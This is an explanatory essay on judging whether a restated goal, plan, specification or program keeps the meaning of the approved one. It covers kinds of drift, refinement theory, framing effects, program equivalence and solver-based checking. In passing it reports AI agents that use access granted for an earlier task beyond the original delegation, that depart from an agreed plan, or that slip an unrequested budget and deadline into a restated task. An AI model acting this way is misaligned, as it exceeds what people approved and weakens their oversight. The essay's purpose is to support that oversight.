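# Judging whether a restated goal, plan or specification means the same as the approved one

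## What has to be judged, and how can a restatement go wrong?

People who delegate work usually approve a text before the work begins, such as an instruction, a plan, a specification or sometimes a whole program. Whoever does the work seldom follows that text word for word. A builder works from drawings that an engineer made from the client's brief, and a tax office follows guidance that restates a statute in plainer language. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and send messages on someone's behalf, go through several versions in a single job, turning a request into a plan, the plan into steps and the steps into code. Each version should mean the same as what the person approved, and someone has to judge whether it does.

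The *approved text* is the instruction, plan, specification, law or program that the person in charge accepted. A *restatement* is any later version that someone offers as having the same meaning, such as a paraphrase, a summary, a revised plan, a translation or a rewritten program. *Drift* is any difference in meaning between the two, intended or not. The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether the restatement preserves the meaning.

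Software teams already work with such chains. Anthropic's course page *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* describes an engineer who gives the company's coding agent an approved specification and asks for a plan that names the files to change, the order of the work and the tests that will prove it. The agent cannot edit anything until the engineer accepts the plan. The team then saves the plan, and a later review checks the finished code against it. This requires at least two comparisons, plan against specification and code against plan. The page also advises the team to update the plan in the same step when the code departs from it. A reviewer who then finds that the code matches the plan still has to check the logged earlier version to learn what the engineer originally accepted.

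The judge can be a model. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the company's coding agent has an automatic mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and sessions start in that mode by default on several subscription plans.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives an example of a restatement awaiting approval. A user asks an assistant to book a business trip to London on given dates, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf, through a saved travel account. The assistant restates the task as a list and asks whether it has understood, but the list includes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, neither of which the user mentioned. The question gives the user a chance to remove them, but a user who skims the list and answers yes approves them.

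### Seven kinds of drift

Take an invented instruction from a company to its AI agent:

> Archive customer records older than seven years unless they are under legal hold, and tell the data office before deleting anything.

A legal hold is an order to preserve records because a lawsuit or an investigation may need them. Each restatement below makes one change.

| Kind of drift | Restatement | A case that exposes it |
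|---|---|---|
| Dropped exception | Archive customer records older than seven years, and tell the data office before deleting anything. | A nine-year-old record under hold |
| "All" for "some" | Archive customer records older than seven years unless they are under legal hold, and tell the data office before deleting everything. | The agent deletes one record and tells nobody |
| "May" for "must" | You may archive customer records older than seven years unless they are under legal hold, and must tell the data office before deleting anything. | The agent archives nothing |
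| Changed order | Archive customer records older than seven years unless they are under legal hold, and tell the data office after deleting anything. | The office objects, too late |
| Moved boundary | Archive customer records at least seven years old unless they are under legal hold, and tell the data office before deleting anything. | A record exactly seven years old |
| Redefined term | The approved sentence, plus a note: "legal hold" means a hold that a court has ordered. | A record that the company's own lawyers have frozen |
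| Added authority | Archive customer records older than seven years unless they are under legal hold, delete the originals, and tell the data office before deleting anything. | The agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete |

The dropped exception is the sort of loss to expect when an agent shortens its own instructions, since an exception looks like detail.

Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement disagreed over a single verb. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, explains that in a treaty "shall" generally creates an obligation, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. The final draft, as The Hill's *Negotiator* reported, said developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" on economy-wide emission targets. The United States wanted "should", because a binding target would have meant sending the deal to a hostile Congress. According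 to Bodansky, the "shall" was an error that made a non-binding provision binding, and correcting it was the last issue the negotiators settled.

A redefined term is harder to catch, because the sentence stays the same while the definition changes in a glossary, a database field or the reader's mind. Lee and Zdancewic, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, observe that comparisons between access-control or privacy policies are very sensitive to defined terms, so a small change in vocabulary may leave two similar policies with no clear relation.

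A restatement often adds authority by changing how words in the approved text are used. The approved sentence mentions deletion only to say that if something has to be deleted, the data office must be told first. The restatement turns deletion into a task. Authority can also carry over from one task to the next. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures in people's interactions with agents, describes agents that use access granted for an earlier task in later activities beyond the original delegation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a similar classification, uses "execution deviation" for agents that depart from the course of work they had agreed on with the user.

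### Meaning as a set of permitted behaviours

To compare an instruction with its restatement, a judge needs some account of what an instruction means. The philosopher David Lewis (1975) gives a suitable one in *A problem about permission*. He imagines a game in which one player gives orders and another tries to obey. The orders given so far allow some courses of events, which Lewis calls the "sphere of permissibility", and rule out the rest. The sphere starts as the set of all courses of events, and each command shrinks it. If P is the present sphere and [φ] is the set of courses in which φ comes true, then commanding φ leaves P ∩ [φ], the courses in both sets.

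In the running example, the order to archive rules out every course of events in which an old, unheld record stays where it is. The clause about the data office rules out every course of events in which a deletion comes before the notice. For the purpose of judging restatements, the meaning of the instruction is the set of courses of events that remain. The approved text, A, and the restatement, R, are *equivalent* if they permit and require exactly the same behaviour, whatever words they use. A *distinguishing example* is a concrete situation that the two treat differently, like those in the right-hand column above. One such example is enough to prove that A and R differ.

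Lewis's game allows whatever nobody has forbidden. That is a poor default for an agent with access to a customer database, and OpenAI instead requires the assistant to keep strictly to a scope agreed with the user, even if a step outside that scope seems to be in the user's interest. Suppose the company holds five records and the agent may archive a record only if the text orders or allows it. The table shows which records the agent may archive under A and under four restatements.

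| Record | Age | Legal hold | A | R: same rule, new words | R: over ten years, unless on hold | R: over seven years, hold or not | R: over ten years, hold or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 years | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 8 years | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | exactly 7 years | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 4 | 11 years | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
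| 5 | 3 years | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| **R compared with A** | | | | equivalent | tightening | loosening | partial overlap |

A *tightening* permits only part of what A permitted. Here, the agent can no longer archive record 2. A *loosening* permits something that A did not, here the archiving of record 4. The restatement in the last column does both, so neither text permits everything the other does. The tool described in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* sorts rewritten access rules in the same four ways, labeling the new set "equivalent", "less permissive", "more permissive" or "incomparable" relative to the old.

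A table like this reveals a difference only if it includes a case where the two wordings give different results. "At least seven years old" and "older than seven years" differ only on record 3, so a company with no record exactly seven years old would see two identical columns. AWS criticizes ordinary testing for the same reason, saying that questions such as whether Alice can view a given document catch only the obvious faults.

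An instruction can require actions as well as permit them. A *requires* the agent to archive records 1 and 2, so only one result for the archive is acceptable. If R replaces "must" with "may", four results are acceptable: the agent archives both records, only the first, only the second, or neither. The column of yeses and noes stays the same, yet R now permits behaviour that A ruled out. The ten-year rule has a related defect. It gives the agent no new power over any record, so a judge who looks only for new powers will let it pass, but an agent that follows it leaves record 2 in place and so fails to do what A required. To stay wholly within A, R can narrow only the choices that A left open, as "Tell the data office at least a day before deleting anything" does. Engineers call this kind of change refinement, which means replacing a specification with one that permits only behaviour the original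 also permitted.

It is harder to determine what a permission allows than what a command requires, and Lewis found no simple rule for permissions. In his example, a master who has ordered a week of carrying rocks relents and allows Friday off, but presumably he has not allowed the day to be spent drinking in his wine cellar. A permission makes permissible only some of the courses of events in which the permitted thing happens, and its wording does not determine which ones. The same problem arises when a restatement says that the agent "may clean up after archiving". The agent may probably delete some temporary copies, but whether it may also delete the originals depends on what everyone took for granted.

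A judge also has to decide whose reading of the approved text counts. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith ask for requests to be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may like several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content altered. OpenAI notes that a user might forget a "not", and wants the model to ask before it does anything consequential. A restatement that restores the missing "not" changes the approved words but may match what the user intended, so a judge can defend either verdict. The judge should still report the correction, because only the person who approved the text knows which version was meant.

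### Two ways for the judge to be wrong

A judge makes a *false approval* when it accepts a restatement whose meaning has changed, and a *false rejection* when it rejects one whose meaning is intact. Judges are usually measured by the share of their verdicts that are right, which doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a judge catches drift, so false approvals and false rejections have to be measured separately. Suppose an agent produces 100 restatements and five of them have drifted. A judge who accepts everything is 95 percent accurate, with false approvals on five out of five drifted versions and no false rejections among the 95 faithful ones. An overly cautious judge who rejects all five drifted versions and five faithful ones is also 95 percent accurate, but has no false approvals and five false rejections out of 95. The accuracy of a judge who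 accepts everything rises as drift becomes rarer.

The two errors also have different consequences. If the judge passes the version that orders the agent to delete the originals, the company may permanently lose files. If the judge refuses a faithful version, someone has to write another or explain the first. This is a reason to prefer a suspicious judge for most work with irreversible steps. But suspicion also causes problems when a person has to deal with every query. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything automatically, which would make them like the judge who accepts all 100.

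### Why similar wording proves little

The number of words changed is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed, though a judge in a hurry may rely on it. In the 21-word running example, replacing "before" with "after" changes only one word but deprives the data office of any chance to object. The following version keeps eight of the 21 words and reverses the order of the clauses, yet asks for exactly the same conduct: "Notify the data office ahead of any deletion. Every customer record aged over seven years goes into the archive, legal holds excepted."

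Congress made a one-word mistake of this kind in the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, writing "less" where it meant "more". The Act let parties appeal certain rulings if they did so "not less than 7 days" after the order. Steinman (2007), in *"Less" Is "More"?*, points out that the aim was a seven-day deadline, but the words created a seven-day waiting period with no outer limit. Judges disagreed sharply over whether a court could read the sentence as its opposite. Congress eventually changed the phrase to "not more than 10 days" in *111th Congress Public Law 16* (2009).

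Extensive rewording may or may not preserve a rule's meaning, and reading the new version is an unreliable way to tell. AWS gives an example from a photo-sharing application. One rule lets users view and comment on a photo if they own it, or if it is a non-private PNG or JPEG file. To make this easier to read, a developer splits it into three shorter rules: owners may see their own photos, anyone may see image files, and nobody may see private files. The new set is less permissive than the original, though it looks equivalent, because "nobody" includes the owners, who can no longer open their own private photos. A second rewrite, also split up and reworded, drops the general ban and adds "unless the file is private" to the rule about image files, and it is equivalent to the original.

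To reach these verdicts, the tool translates each set of rules into a logical formula that covers every possible request. It then passes the formulas to a solver, a program that looks for a request on which the two sets disagree. It does not measure how closely the sets resemble each other. AWS has proved that this method produces neither false approvals nor false rejections. If the tool confirms a property such as equivalence, that property holds for all requests, and if it reports a failure, at least one real request demonstrates it. Both guarantees apply to rules written in Cedar, a language designed with this kind of analysis in mind. The sentence about customer records is in English, so somebody would have to translate it into Cedar before the tool could check it, and that translation would be another restatement to judge.

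## Must a restatement mean exactly the same, or only stay within what was approved?

A judge can require identical wording, equivalence, refinement, or only a version that serves the same purpose. The table applies these standards to four versions of the instruction about customer records. For the last row, assume the company wanted to save storage space.

| Restatement | Identical wording | Equivalence | Refinement | Same purpose |
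|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approved sentence, with "legal hold" redefined as a hold that a court ordered | yes | no | no | no |
| New words and clause order, same conduct | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Tell the data office at least a day before deleting anything" | no | no | yes | yes |
| "Compress the old records where they are" in place of "archive" | no | no | no | yes |

A computer can instantly check whether a restatement has the same wording as the approved text, but this check misses redefined terms and rejects every paraphrase. It is therefore of little use for an agent that has to turn a sentence into steps and code.

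Purpose is the most forgiving standard, but it is hard to apply because the approved sentence gives no reason for archiving. If the company wanted to keep old customer data away from its sales staff, compressing the files doesn't help, since the staff can still open them. A judge who rules on purpose has to compare the restatement with the reason for the instruction, which the person in charge may never have written down. Choosing between equivalence and refinement is harder.

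### How refinement works

Refinement comes from a method of programming that starts from a specification and works towards an efficient program in small steps. In *On the notion of correct refinement of programs*, the computer scientist Ralph-Johan Back (1980) asked what each step has to preserve. He considered requiring exactly the same input and output "clearly too restrictive in many cases", so he looked for the weakest condition that still keeps the method sound. By his definition, a program P′ correctly refines P if P′ satisfies every specification that P satisfies. If each refines the other, the two are equivalent.

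His example is a program that computes X to the power Y by multiplication. It keeps three numbers, u, v and z, such that uᵛ × z always equals Xʸ. At the start, u is X, v is Y and z is 1. When v reaches 0, z is the answer. The first draft's only instruction for getting there is to decrease v while keeping the equation true. One refinement subtracts 1 from v and multiplies z by u. Another halves v and squares u when v is even, and otherwise does the same as the first. For 3 to the power 10, the first takes ten steps and the second takes five. Both are correct, but neither is equivalent to the instruction, which allowed either way of decreasing v.

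Carroll Morgan's textbook *Programming from Specifications* treats a specification as a contract between a client and a programmer. One version refines another if it is better for the client, just as an item that is water-resistant at depth is better than one that is only splash-proof. The programmer can refine a specification by promising more about the result, such as the non-negative square root of a number where the contract asked for any square root, or by making the program work in more situations, such as for a wider range of numbers.

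That second kind of improvement is dangerous in an instruction to an agent. Under Morgan's contract, the programmer promises nothing about situations the contract does not cover, so any behaviour there is acceptable, including useful behaviour. An agent that extends the archiving rule to records over five years old also "works in more situations", but it archives files that nobody asked it to touch. For refinement to protect the company, anything the approved text does not mention must count as forbidden. In *Refinement Calculus as a Theory of Contracts*, Back (2010) includes in the contract what each agent may do and who is to blame if things go wrong.

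A restatement is often more detailed than the original, as when one line of a plan becomes forty commands. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, handle this by requiring only the system's externally visible behaviour, not its internal steps, to stay within what the original allows.

Lamport (1996), in *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, gives the example of a digital clock with tape over its minute display. A natural description of the clock is that the hour advances at every step. Once the tape comes off, 59 steps out of 60 leave the hour unchanged, so the clock no longer fits the description, even though the hour display behaves as it did before. Lamport fixes the description by allowing steps in which the hour stays the same.

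The judge still has to decide what counts as visible. Suppose an agent archives every old record and then puts back the ones under legal hold. It ends with the same archive as an agent that left the held records alone. The two did the same thing if only the final state counts, but a lawyer who looked for a held record before it was put back would have seen a difference.

Refinement has a practical advantage when each restatement is based on the last. Morgan (2009) points out in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering* that someone who refines a program every day still has a refinement of the original at the end of the week. If each restatement only has to be close to the one before, the final version can end up far from the original, because small departures in the same direction add up.

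### Doing nothing, and promising the impossible

A clock that stops also satisfies Lamport's repaired description, so he has to add a separate condition that the clock keeps advancing.

The same problem arises whenever the approved text only rules things out. The University of Oxford's *CSP Refinement*, part of the manual for an automatic refinement checker, describes a basic test in which process Q refines process P if P can perform every sequence of events that Q can. STOP, a process that does nothing, passes this test against every P. Likewise, an agent that never starts work complies with a text that only forbids archiving held records and deleting files without notice.

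Back found a similar result for programs. If "correct" means only that any answer the program gives is right, a program that runs forever refines every other program. If the program must also finish, a refinement may finish on more inputs than the original but never on fewer.

The Oxford manual's remedy is to compare what each process can refuse to do as well as what it can do. STOP refuses everything, so it no longer passes as a refinement of a process that must respond. A stronger test also detects a process that runs internal steps forever without doing anything visible, like an agent that keeps revising its plan. The customer-records restatement has to keep the "must" in front of "archive". It probably needs a deadline too, since an agent that intends to archive the files eventually can put it off for years.

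The opposite fault is a restatement that nobody can carry out. No course of events satisfies "Archive the old records today, and change nothing in the database until tomorrow", so it permits nothing that the approved text ruled out. Morgan calls the extreme case "magic", a specification that refines every other but that no computer can execute. A judge who tests for refinement should therefore also check that there is at least one way to comply with the restatement.

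### How a permitted choice can give away a secret

Suppose the company also wants a six-digit label on each archived record and says any number will do. The agent restates this as "use the customer's date of birth". The company allowed every label this produces, so by the ordinary test the restatement is a refinement. But anyone who sees the labels and knows the rule can work out the customers' dates of birth.

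Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2006) gives a version in which a program has a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. The instruction "choose any value for v" reveals nothing about h, but "set v to h" is a legitimate way to carry it out and reveals h completely. This happens because ordinary refinement applies to each result separately, while secrecy depends on which other results an observer has to consider possible.

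Morgan solves this by tracking the shadow of h, which is the set of values h might have as far as the observer can tell. Suppose h is 0 or 1. If the old program chooses v freely, the shadow is still {0, 1} afterwards. If the new program copies h into v, the shadow becomes {0} or {1}. Under the stricter test, whenever the new program can end with some values of v and h, the old program must be able to end with the same values and a shadow contained in the new program's shadow. The copying program fails because {0, 1} is not contained in {0} or in {1}. It still fails if it then overwrites v with 0, because the observer may already have seen the copied value.

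Morgan concludes that refinement preserves only the kinds of properties chosen beforehand. The University of Oxford manual gives the example of replacing an aluminium rivet with a stronger iron one, which may be fine in a bridge but not in an aircraft, where weight matters. If the approved text leaves a choice open, a judge has to know whether the agent's choice affects privacy, cost or anything else.

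### When the approved text has several readings

Back left the size of each decrease in v open on purpose, and any choice was fine. An ambiguity is different, because the person in charge may accept only one of the readings. "Older than seven years" could mean seven years since the record's creation or seven years since its last change. If a record was created nine years ago and changed two years ago, the agent must archive it on the first reading and leave it alone on the second.

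Anyone who picks one reading when writing a restatement has made a decision for the company. The judge should therefore compare the restatement with each reasonable reading of the approved wording and reach one of three verdicts.

| Restatement of "older than seven years" | Age runs from creation | Age runs from last change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "over seven years old" | same | same | same on every reading |
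| "created more than seven years ago" | same | different | same on some readings |
| "older than ten years" | different | different | same on none |

The first verdict means that the restatement has added no new decision. It does not mean that the agent can start, because the question is still open and the agent will have to settle it when it reaches the nine-year-old record. On the second verdict, the judge should show that record to the person in charge and ask what to do with it. Only the third verdict is an outright rejection.

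Sometimes an agent can look for an action that is acceptable on every reading. Suppose the seven years before a record is archived could run from its creation or from its last change. If the agent archives only records that nobody has changed for seven years, it won't archive any that either reading protects. But if the company meant seven years from creation, the agent may fail to archive records it was told to archive. Facts can also remove the ambiguity. If nobody ever changes a record after creating it, both readings give the same date.

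*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) represents what a user wants as the set of programs the user would accept, which only the user knows. A request to create a file at a given location leaves out its contents, its owner and who may open it. The user may have some of these in mind and take others for granted. The paper's system, Astrogator, expresses the request as a precise query in near-English. The user confirms the query and resolves any ambiguity, and Astrogator then checks the code against it. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83 percent of cases and identified incorrect code in 92 percent. Even code that passes may not be what the user wanted, because the query usually allows more programs than the user would accept.

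### Whether sameness of meaning is a clear idea

Some philosophers have doubted that "means the same" is clear enough to serve as a standard. W. V. Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), pointed out that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may apply to exactly the same animals without having the same meaning. He was not satisfied with the obvious explanation, that a creature could have one organ without the other, whereas no one could be a bachelor without being an unmarried man. He thought this "could" was no clearer than the sameness of meaning it was supposed to explain, and that attempts to define either one were circular.

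H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson's *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) replied that people can use a distinction reliably without being able to define it. Listeners who are told that a three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types do not believe it, but if they are told that a three-year-old is an adult, they wonder what the speaker means by "adult". People agree about new cases as well as familiar ones, which is hard to explain if there is no distinction.

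Their reply is enough to justify asking a judge for a verdict, but Quine's problem still arises in practice. Suppose every record over seven years old happens to have a number below 40,000, and no newer record does. "Archive records numbered below 40,000" then selects the right files today but may select the wrong ones next year. Whether the two rules are equivalent depends on which situations the judge counts as possible, and this can't be determined from the wording alone.

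Rudolf Carnap had already proposed a stricter test in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). Two sentences are "intensionally isomorphic" if they have the same structure and each part of one is logically equivalent to the corresponding part of the other. "2 + 5" and "II plus V" pass, while "7" and "2 + 5" do not. Benson Mates objected in *Synonymity* (1950) that even this was not strict enough for sentences about beliefs. Even if "lawyer" and "attorney" are synonyms, somebody might doubt that whoever believes all lawyers are honest believes all attorneys are honest. Nobody doubts the same statement with "lawyers" in both places. If synonyms must be interchangeable even in sentences like these, perhaps no two expressions are synonyms. This hardly matters for an archiving rule, because the same files move either way, but it matters more when a person has to read the restatement and decide.

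### Equivalent wordings, different choices

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They told 152 people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose Program A. Another group read about the same programs, described by how many people would die. Under Program A, 400 people would die. Under Program B, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Most of this group chose Program B.

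*Framing effects and rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, disputes the usual argument that people are irrational if they respond differently to logically equivalent descriptions. "80 percent survive" and "20 percent die" have the same logical implications, but a patient also knows which one the doctor chose to say, and that choice may carry information. Suppose doctors who think well of a treatment talk about survival 80 percent of the time, and doctors who don't do so 40 percent of the time. If the patient starts with even odds that the doctor thinks well of the treatment, hearing "survive" raises the chance to two in three. Sher and McKenzie's earlier *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* calls two wordings "information equivalent" only if the listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

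The argument is convincing for simple descriptions such as survival rates, where Sher and McKenzie cite experiments showing that the wording carries relevant information. They say it is less clear how much the argument explains in risky choices like the disease problem, so it does not explain away Tversky and Kahneman's result.

Either way, logical equivalence is not enough for a summary that someone will use to make a decision. The running example could become "Keep records in the live database if they are seven years old or less, or under legal hold, and archive the rest." Among records with a known age, the same ones would be archived as before. But a clerk who finds an undated record would probably leave it alone under the original wording and archive it with "the rest" under the new one. Language models can also respond differently to logically equivalent wordings.

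### Which standard suits which text

A restated prohibition needs to be a refinement of the approved one, which means it can be stricter but not looser. Under the ban on deleting without notice, for example, an agent that gives a day's notice, or never deletes anything, still complies. The judge can concentrate on whether the restatement loosens the rule, though a stricter rule may interfere with another duty, such as an order to erase certain data immediately.

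For a goal, refinement must include the obligation to get the work done, or an agent that does nothing will meet the standard. The method can stay open. Serving the same purpose is a reasonable standard only if the person in charge has approved both the purpose and limits on how to pursue it. For example, "Free up a fifth of the database by Friday without deleting anything" allows either archiving or compression.

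A restated procedure has to keep the steps that other people see or rely on, in the same order. The agent can add internal steps between them. If an auditor will compare the agent's log with the plan, every step is visible, and the restatement should be equivalent at that level of detail.

A restated definition must mean exactly the same as the approved one, because narrowing a term can either tighten or loosen the rules that use it. Suppose an agent is told to archive customer records except those under legal hold. It will archive too little if "customer record" no longer covers closed accounts, and too much if "legal hold" no longer covers holds by the company's own lawyers. A single definition may be used in dozens of rules, as a condition in some and an exception in others, so a judge cannot assume that a narrower version is more cautious.

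## How can rewritten code be shown to behave like the original?

Programs are easier to compare than English instructions, because a judge can run both versions and the programming language defines what most lines do. AI agents often refactor code, which means restructuring it without changing its behaviour. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, studied 14,998 sets of changes by coding agents to open-source Java projects, and the agents explicitly set out to refactor in 26.1 percent of them.

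### What counts as the same behaviour

Two programs are equivalent if they behave the same way on every input. As with plans, someone first has to decide which inputs and which behaviour count. *Functionally Equivalent or Not* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing programs, makes both choices explicit, along with any assumptions about the programs' environment.

A program's output nearly always counts as part of its behavior. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) also includes exceptions (the error signals that interrupt a program), the timing of actions and any stored data visible from outside.

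Comparisons of decimal results have to allow small differences, because computers round decimals and a harmless change in the order of additions can alter the last digits. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, accepts a decimal result that differs from the original by up to about a billionth of its size. These small differences can add up over many rewrites.

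Some programs never finish on some inputs. Under a strict definition, equivalent programs finish on exactly the same inputs and give the same output when they do. A lenient definition requires the same output only on inputs where both finish. Under the lenient definition, a program that never finishes on any input matches every other program, much as Back found for refinement. It matches both a program that returns 0 and one that returns 1, so two lenient approvals in a row can replace the first with the second.

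A tester cannot wait forever, so in practice a time limit replaces the strict definition. In *T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents move machine-learning code from one framework to another, a complete run may take up to roughly twice as long as the original. A slower version scores zero on that check, even if it would eventually have given the right answer.

### Why no algorithm can settle every case

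No algorithm can correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish on a given input.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves the halting problem. If one did, someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses the algorithm to check whether that program finishes when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would finish if and only if it did not, which is a contradiction.

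For any P and x, we can write two short programs: Q, which runs P on x, discards the result and returns 0, and Z, which returns 0 immediately. Under the strict definition, Q and Z are equivalent exactly when P finishes on x. A perfect equivalence checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

The lenient definition doesn't help, because if Q returns 1 instead of 0, then Q and Z are leniently equivalent exactly when P never finishes on x.

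Considering only programs that always finish doesn't help either. Let program C take a number n, run P on x for at most n steps, and return 1 if P has finished by then and 0 otherwise. C always finishes, and it is equivalent to Z exactly when P never finishes on x. If P finishes after ten billion steps, C and Z give the same result for every n below ten billion. A tester who tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find the difference. But if P never finishes, the results will always match, and no number of matches will prove that C and Z are equivalent.

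For many pairs of programs, it is still easy to tell whether they behave the same. A checker can accept only a simple language, as AWS's tool for access rules does, or it can sometimes leave a pair undecided, as the tool in *Functionally Equivalent or Not* does with its third verdict, "unclear".

### Equivalence as a search for a difference

If two programs have no loops and take inputs of fixed size, there are only finitely many cases to compare, so their equivalence is decidable. Testing every case is rarely practical, though. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 585 years.

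Alternatively, a solver can search for a difference between two logical formulas, as AWS's tool does. Suppose one version of the archiving rule selects a record if it is "old and not held", and another if it is "not (held or not old)". The solver looks for values of "old" and "held" that make exactly one of the two formulas true. There are none, so the rules are equivalent.

A person can check all four combinations of two conditions by hand, but 60 conditions have about a billion billion combinations. The problem is coNP-complete. It is in the class coNP because every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, in this case a combination for which the two versions give different results. "Complete" means it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. An algorithm that solved it quickly in all cases would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every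 problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave researchers a more specific reason to expect the worst cases to take exponential time. Under the hypothesis, there is some fixed c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a formula of a certain simple form, needs time 2ᶜⁿ on formulas with n variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm's running time is still 2 to some power, but that power grows more slowly than n.

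This makes no difference to anyone checking code today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers every input that fits in a computer's memory. Existing solvers are useful because formulas from real programs usually have regular patterns that let solvers rule out many combinations at once.

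### How a solver checks one line of arithmetic

Suppose an agent tidies a routine that finds a record in a sorted list by repeatedly computing the midpoint between two positions, a and b. The agent changes the midpoint calculation from (a + b) / 2 to a + (b − a) / 2.

The two are equal in ordinary algebra, but the computer stores each position as a 32-bit signed integer and drops the fraction when it divides. The largest such integer is 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. A result too large to store *overflows*, and Java wraps it around to the other end of the range, so a large positive result can turn negative.

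| a | b | (a + b) / 2 | a + (b − a) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 2³⁰ | 2³⁰ | a + b overflows, and Java returns −2³⁰ | 2³⁰ |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −2,000,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 | 0 | b − a overflows, and Java returns −2,147,483,648 |

In the second row, a + b is 2³¹, one more than the largest number that fits. Tests on lists of a few thousand records never trigger this overflow, because the positions are too small. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the binary search in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that the overflow had gone unnoticed there for about nine years.

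A solver can find it without running either version:

1. Represent a and b as 32 unknown bits each, and use the same bits for both versions.
2. Write the result of each version as a formula over those bits, following the language's rules for overflow and rounding.
3. Add whatever the rest of the program guarantees, which here is that 0 ≤ a ≤ b.
4. Add the condition that the two results differ.
5. Have the solver search for bits that satisfy everything at once.

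For Java, the solver can return a = b = 2³⁰, an input on which the two versions differ. If it showed that no such input existed, the versions would agree on every permitted input.

Omitting step 3 or getting it wrong can cause either kind of error. Without it, the solver might return a = 3 and b = 0, and the judge would reject the rewrite over a case that never arises in a search. If someone adds the assumption that no list has more than a billion records, the solver will confirm that the versions are equivalent, but the approval will be false once the company has a longer list.

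The verdict also depends on the programming language. In C, signed integer overflow is *undefined behaviour*, meaning that the language standard places no requirement on what the program does. A checker for C therefore tests for refinement. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule that the new version must return the same value wherever the original returns a well-defined one, but may do anything where the original has undefined behaviour. An intermediate rule covers invalid values that haven't yet caused undefined behaviour. For 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the rewritten midpoint passes this test. Changing it back would fail, because the original overflows on some inputs for which the rewrite returns a well-defined value.

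The Java rewrite is neither equivalent to the original nor a refinement of it, but most programmers would prefer it because a position in a list should not be negative. A checker can report the difference, but classifying it as an improvement requires knowing the purpose of the task or having a person decide. *Functionally Equivalent or Not* makes the same point about added behaviour.

### Checking each translation instead of the translator

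Compilers, which turn a programmer's code into machine instructions, make many such rewrites to speed programs up. Proving that a compiler is correct for every program it might receive is very hard, so *translation validation* checks each translation after the compiler produces it.

According to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), Pnueli and colleagues introduced the idea in 1998 and demonstrated it on one program translated from a language called Signal into C. Their validator suited the output of one translator. In 2000, George Necula applied the idea to the widely used GNU C compiler by comparing the program before and after each stage of optimization. Later researchers validated the compiled form of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 9,500 lines of C.

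The approach suits AI agents well because it checks each rewrite separately, and nobody can prove that a language model will always rewrite code correctly. The checker doesn't need to know how the model produced the rewrite.

The best-known validator today is Alive2, which uses the solver method described above to check changes made by LLVM, a set of compiler components used for C, Rust and many other languages. In *Alive2* (2021), Nuno Lopes and colleagues reported finding 47 new bugs when they ran it on LLVM's own test suite, even though LLVM was a mature compiler that many experts had worked on for years.

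Liao and colleagues describe three limits of Alive2. It can run out of time on long or complicated code, especially with division or multiplication of large numbers. It checks one number size at a time, so a result for 32-bit numbers does not cover 64-bit ones. And it checks only a fixed number of rounds of any loop.

The paper's own tool, Trivet, combines a language model with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Trivet splits the problem into cases according to where undefined behaviour could occur. It proves the routine cases itself and leaves gaps in the proof for the model to fill. At the same time, the model looks for an input that shows the rewrite is wrong. Lean checks each proof or counterexample, and Trivet stops when Lean accepts one.

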